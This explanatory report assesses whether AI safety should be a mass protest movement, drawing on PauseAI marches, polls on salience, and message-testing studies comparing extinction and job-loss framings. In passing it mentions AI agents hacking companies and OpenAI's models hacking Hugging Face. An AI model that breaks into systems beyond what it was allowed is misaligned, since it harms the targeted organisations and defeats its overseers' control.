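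Elmore disagrees about data centres. In WXXI's *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), a public broadcasting interview, she said that a national halt could be "a good stopgap measure", because each new generation of AI needs many more chips. She would still prefer chip controls adopted worldwide for safety. Her argument supports a national halt much better than it supports one town turning away a data centre, since the company can build in another town.

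Others think the way to engage the public is through worries about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), argue that mobilising people around these concerns can make AI more salient and create "policy demand" for measures that reduce AI risks in general. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that have organised will shape the result.

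Leicht accepts that salience helps block proposals. The coalition against the moratorium ranged from artists in Nashville to people who fear extinction, and its members only had to agree that they disliked the moratorium. He thinks the coalition has little idea what to ask for now.

He also doubts that anyone could steer a mass movement. Useful policies change as AI changes, but supporters often see changing demands as betrayal. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would be making an unworkable demand today. Road safety campaigners could use death counts to decide when to move on from seatbelts to speed limits, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction that way.

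PauseAI's answer is one simple demand and a firm structure. Local groups adopt a charter, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. This may control what the groups say, but not what Congress does with the anger they help to raise. There are also signs of drift inside the movement. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, a director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who joined PauseAI's London march in February 2026 over present-day harms came round to a pause "of their own accord". An attendee replied that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand.

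The two sides should expect different answers to an open-ended poll question asking people who rank AI among their top issues what the government should do about it. PauseAI's case would be stronger if many people mentioned limits on the most powerful systems, and Leicht's would be stronger if most talked about electricity bills and jobs. The closest existing result, TrueDot's poll on data centres, favours Leicht because more voters worried about electricity bills than about harms from AI.

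### Would a movement split the parties or discredit experts?

The forum post *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* argues that campaigners will struggle to keep their other political views out of the message, and so will alienate one party. Da Rui and Fournes plan to avoid this by using nonpartisan language and building alliances across the political mainstream.

The protests were probably too small to have caused the wider party gap in September 2026. If President Trump's stance caused it, supporters can argue that the protests were not to blame, but a party leader could then undo much of a movement's nonpartisan work. If repeated polls showed the gap widening mainly among people who had heard of the protests, that would count against the movement, while a similar change among people who had never heard of them would suggest another cause.

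Leicht worries that the public will judge experts by the protesters' worst behaviour. He notes that radical activists can help moderates when people see the two as clearly separate, but thinks this is unlikely for AI because the same donors may fund both. PauseAI says its protests are peaceful and that it leaves detailed policy to other organisations. But even PauseAI and PauseAI US have trouble looking separate, and one commenter told da Rui and Fournes that no disclaimer would solve this while the two share a name.

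The risk has some basis in real events. Transformer reports that a man arrested over an April 2026 petrol bomb attack on the home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht's warning would be supported if people who had read about such events trusted AI safety researchers less than a randomly chosen group who had not, and weakened if both groups trusted them equally.

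### Why the case for protest depends on salience

If about 70% of people already agree with the protesters, a protest can lose more supporters than it can gain. Suppose it wins over a tenth of the 30% who don't agree and puts off a tenth of the 70% who do. It gains 3 points and loses 7, so support falls from 70% to 66%. To break even, it would have to win over non-supporters at about 2.3 times the rate at which it puts off supporters (70 divided by 30).

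Salience has much more room to rise than support does, since only about 1% of Americans name technology as the country's main problem. A politician might reasonably pay more attention to a rise from 1% to 3% on that question than to a fall from 70% to 66% in support for a slowdown. Raising salience is also safer for protesters when a large majority already agrees with them, because if everyone came to care a little more, most of the new pressure would come from their side. This would not hold if the protest mainly energised its opponents.

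The ceiling on support applies to a slowdown, but not to PauseAI's actual demand. Few voters chose a temporary ban over safety standards, so there are still many people to persuade. Support could also become firmer, since 36% of respondents in Verasight's poll strongly favoured a pause and 31% only somewhat favoured it.

Public concern about AI can also fall without any protest. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the EA Forum, cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. A drop that large is surprising because Pew's measure of general concern in the United States has barely moved, and a change in the question could explain some of it. If the drop is real, protesters have to rebuild some of the concern that was lost.

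The best test would be to interview the same people before and after a large protest. The case for protest would hold up if more of them ranked AI as a high priority afterwards and about as many still wanted it slowed. It would look weak if support for slowing AI fell and AI ranked the same among their priorities.

### Can hostile opinion slow AI without marches?

Some people between the two camps argue that public dislike of AI already slows companies down, so campaigners don't need large marches. Journalists write more critical stories when readers want them, which makes it easier for employees to speak out. Institutions such as investors and state attorneys general see something to gain from confronting AI companies, and the companies may spend more on safety to avoid trouble. Local politicians can refuse planning permission. It is easier to use public opinion to stop things than to design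 them, which suits people who want to slow AI.

Data centres are the strongest evidence for this view. Within a year they went from a niche issue in a handful of local fights to a national battleground, according to the description of *Data centers, AI, and the 2026 elections*, a Blood in the Machine podcast episode from October 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares PauseAI's London march, which drew about 300 people, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The petition shows that a few people with a modest, local demand can win, but not that petitions work better than marches, because signing takes much less effort than marching and one building is much easier to stop than an industry.

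Leicht similarly would rather see separate organisations for particular groups and issues, such as artists and copyright, than one broad movement for AI safety. He cites Encode, a youth group that has made progress on laws against child sexual abuse material.

PauseAI's supporters can reply that the Pennsylvania petition also needed organisers, namely the residents who collected signatures. Fournes argues that the public, unlike industries, needs someone to organise it. Companies can also respond to hostile opinion with advertising instead of safety work, much as oil companies promoted a green image.

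Local polls could show how much public opinion affects decisions on data centres without an organised campaign. If towns with similar levels of opposition rejected data centres about equally often with or without one, marches and petitions would look less necessary. If strongly opposed towns without a campaign usually approved the projects, organisers would seem necessary, although they might still achieve more with a petition than with a march.

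## Does worry about AI bring people onto the streets, and which messages move them?

Protests about AI grew during 2026, but the largest that PauseAI has held drew only about 1,000 people. In two studies of campaign messages, people responded least to a message that advanced AI could kill everyone, and more to messages about harms they can picture in their own lives, such as lost jobs. The protests don't clearly follow that pattern.

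### How big have the crowds been?

PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023, consisted of two people. One was Joseph Miller, now the group's director, who described it to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. The main London marches of 2026 were much bigger:

- On 28 February, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, by PauseAI's own count. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on present-day harms.
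- On 21 November, about 1,000 people, most of them young, marched from the BBC to Downing Street to demand a pause, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a Venezuelan newspaper report.
- On 5 December, hundreds took the same route in the March Against the Machines, which Pull the Plug organised with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to Jordan Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

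These crowd estimates are rough. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, put the November crowd in the hundreds, so that crowd may have been closer in size to the December one than the list suggests.

Several hundred people also demonstrated in Stockholm for a pause in AI development (Techkoll, *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen*, 2026). PauseAI's September rally in Berlin was one of the first of its kind in Germany (Walsroder Zeitung, *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt*, 2026). In the United States, a nationwide protest in October included a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026).

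Some opponents already call these protests fake, as Leicht predicted. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, put "protests" in quotation marks when describing September events in San Francisco, in Poland and at OpenAI's office in Bellevue.

### Does a small crowd mean little support?

In September, 1% of American adults, or over 2.5 million people, told Gallup that technology was the country's main problem. If 1% of British adults felt the same way, there would be about 550,000 of them, 550 times the largest London crowd. Protests could therefore grow much larger even if very few people consider technology the main problem and nobody changes their mind about AI.

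The polling doesn't show how many of the people who name technology as an issue would come to a march. They may want cheaper electricity or better rules instead of a pause in AI development. Most of them also live far from any given march and may never hear about it.

PauseAI UK's sign-ups are a better guide, because those people have at least heard of the group. Foot reports that tens of thousands joined the campaign within days in September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so even if everyone at the November march had signed up in September, no more than 5% of the new supporters marched.

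### The British trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, reported on a trial that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. The researchers preregistered the trial, committing to their methods before they saw the results, which makes it harder to pick a flattering finding afterwards.

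On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score of all.

The index is probably relative, with the strongest harm set at 100, because a score of exactly 100 for environmental harms would otherwise be an odd coincidence. Extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. If the index is relative, the scores would be the same whether reading about environmental harms and extinction made 10% and 1.4% more people willing to act, or 1% and 0.14%. The index is good evidence about which message did better, but not about how many people either would bring out.

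The trial also offered participants a real petition for AI regulation, and over a quarter signed it. Signing is firmer evidence than a stated intention, but the overall figure doesn't show which harms led people to sign. Social Change Lab planned to divide participants among eight conditions, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back projects. If it did, each group had about 430 people, and the signing rates of two groups would have to differ by about 6 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

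The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) seems to describe Social Change Lab's research differently. It says that AI-enabled warfare causes the most concern and is "therefore the most likely to prompt" protest. The inference from concern to protest is doubtful, because job losses are often the first harm that people mention in surveys about AI, yet they came well behind environmental harms when the trial measured willingness to act.

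### The American message test

The other study is *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by researchers at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans from opt-in panels. The themes were jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, which here means extinction.

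The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each person saw each message about three times on average. A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often, and above zero if they pick it as most compelling more often than least.

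Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also scored well, and their three scores varied least, so the exact wording seems to matter less there. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Those about inequality and mental health scored poorly, although one message about an AI therapist accounted for much of the mental health result. Messages about existential risk scored lowest.

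According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the paper's results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, and last or second to last in most other groups. The exception for young adults matters to anyone planning a protest, given who marched in November.

This ranking can't show how many people a message would mobilise, because respondents had to pick a favourite and a least favourite even if none of the four messages moved them, or all of them did. The paper presents its results as a measure of what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but it didn't record whether anyone did either. Its focus groups also give a reason to doubt the top result, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

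The two studies reached similar conclusions but tested partly different harms. The American test left out environmental harm, the strongest theme in the British trial, and the British trial left out harm to children from AI companions. Their main shared finding is that job losses move people more than extinction does.

The paper offers three psychological reasons why the extinction message is weak. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These reasons are plausible, but the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

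### Who might turn out?

The paper also uses an earlier Seismic survey to look for people likely to act. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between the two statements in each of 15 opposing pairs about AI and the world. The analysts combined correlated answers into fewer scales, then used a statistical model to sort people with similar scores into 20 groups. They picked out five groups that were concerned about AI and habitually took civic action, and the paper concentrates on two of them.

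"Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are educated, politically engaged and keen users of AI. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are somewhat older, wealthier and more progressive. They worry more about society than about their own work, and 60% of them think there is too little AI regulation.

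The Urbanites look like better prospects for a street protest than the Guardians, because they go to protests much more often than the average citizen. The paper describes the Guardians mainly as voters and petition signers. The message test was a separate survey of Americans and didn't test messages on either group, so the evidence for which messages would move them comes from what they say they worry about.

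### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives an example of how a campaign about everyday harms could also reduce catastrophic risk. If anger over suicides linked to chatbots led to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, those rules could also apply to more dangerous systems. Supporters would not have to believe that AI could cause human extinction. The authors accept that such a campaign could stall at parental controls or age limits. Even if it succeeded, it would produce safety rules rather than a pause, and Leicht's worry that nobody can steer a mass movement would still apply.

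One PauseAI organiser used to favour a version of this approach but gave it up after thinking about it for roughly a year. The organiser had expected recruits to start worrying about extinction risk, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals, but the recruits never came. A Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art shared PauseAI's material and got no response, and media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The organiser now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction in everything it does, and to use current events as occasions to raise it. At a protest accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, for example, the signs and speeches gave extinction as a main reason to care.

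PauseAI recruited hardly any artists, so its experience doesn't show whether people recruited over other harms stay unconvinced about extinction. Copyright was not among the strongest themes in either study. An appeal about jobs or data centres might have done better, especially from a group that people didn't already associate with extinction.

The extinction message can also put off potential supporters. In one online discussion, a commenter who was seriously worried about smaller harms from AI refused to join any movement focused only on extinction, partly because they thought talk of all-powerful AI helps companies' marketing.

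But message tests report averages, while a protest movement needs a small number of people who care enough to organise. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold to campaign with PauseAI because she thinks AI could cause extinction within two years. The activist profiled by Walsroder Zeitung gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics for similar reasons. If one in a thousand British adults reacted as Rehman did, about 55,000 people would do so. The British trial would have included three or four of them, too few to affect its results.

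The London marches allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, and did not mention extinction. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, reported that the marchers were worried about jobs and inequality. Two weeks earlier, PauseAI had marched the same route with at least one placard about a stupid way to die, and its crowd was probably larger, which is the opposite of what the message tests alone would suggest.

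There are other explanations, though. PauseAI had a long list of new supporters to invite, and some people may not have wanted to march twice in a fortnight. The December organisers also invited people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. This helps to recruit through existing groups but could deter conservatives who worry about AI.

Sign-ups surged in September after warnings about extinction, including one from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic. This is harder for critics of the extinction message to explain. But the warnings came from insiders and coincided with news of AI agents hacking real companies, so the danger may have felt much less abstract than it did to people in the British trial six months earlier. Repeating the trial now would show whether the message itself has become more persuasive.

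Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about immediate harms and warning about catastrophe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that American men and women, both liberal and conservative, responded well to a story that began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face, and only then raised catastrophe. However, the story was used to argue for safety rules, not to invite people to a protest. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 American and British participants, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

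### Why do willing people stay at home?

Telling a researcher that you are willing to act takes seconds, but going on a march takes most of a Saturday, a train fare and often a friend to go with. Each person can also reasonably think that one more marcher will make no difference.

Even the petition in the British trial was unusually easy to sign, because participants had just read about AI and had the petition in front of them. If a quarter of all British adults signed a petition, it would have about 14 million signatures, and no petition on AI has come near that. Campaigners, unlike the researchers, have to get people's attention before they can persuade them. Social Change Lab itself warned in its proposal that messages that work in an experiment may not mobilise people outside it.

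In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab says anger is only one of five ingredients a movement needs, and describes protests over AI harms as scattered and local. People living near a planned data centre, by contrast, have a meeting to attend and a decision they could change.

A better test would send people real invitations with different messages and count who turns up. Researchers working with Extinction Rebellion UK have done something close to this for climate events. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes their randomised experiment, which reached over 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The researchers varied the images in adverts for local events, and whether the text urged or politely invited people to come, to see which versions drew more engagement. An AI group could run adverts about extinction in some towns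 and about jobs in others, then compare attendance.

### What does the public think of the protesters?

No published poll appears to measure what people think of AI protesters, or to compare opinion before and after an AI protest. The closest result is the Sentience Institute's finding that most Americans supported public campaigns to slow AI development. But people can support the idea of a campaign and still dislike its protesters, particularly if a march blocks their way to work.

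Such polls are feasible. Social Change Lab commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each around disruptive climate protests in Britain in 2022, the first before the protests began, and found no loss of public support for climate policy. That is mildly reassuring for AI protesters, but most people in Britain already had a settled view of climate change. A national poll also couldn't detect the effect of an AI march of a few hundred people, because too few respondents would have heard of it.
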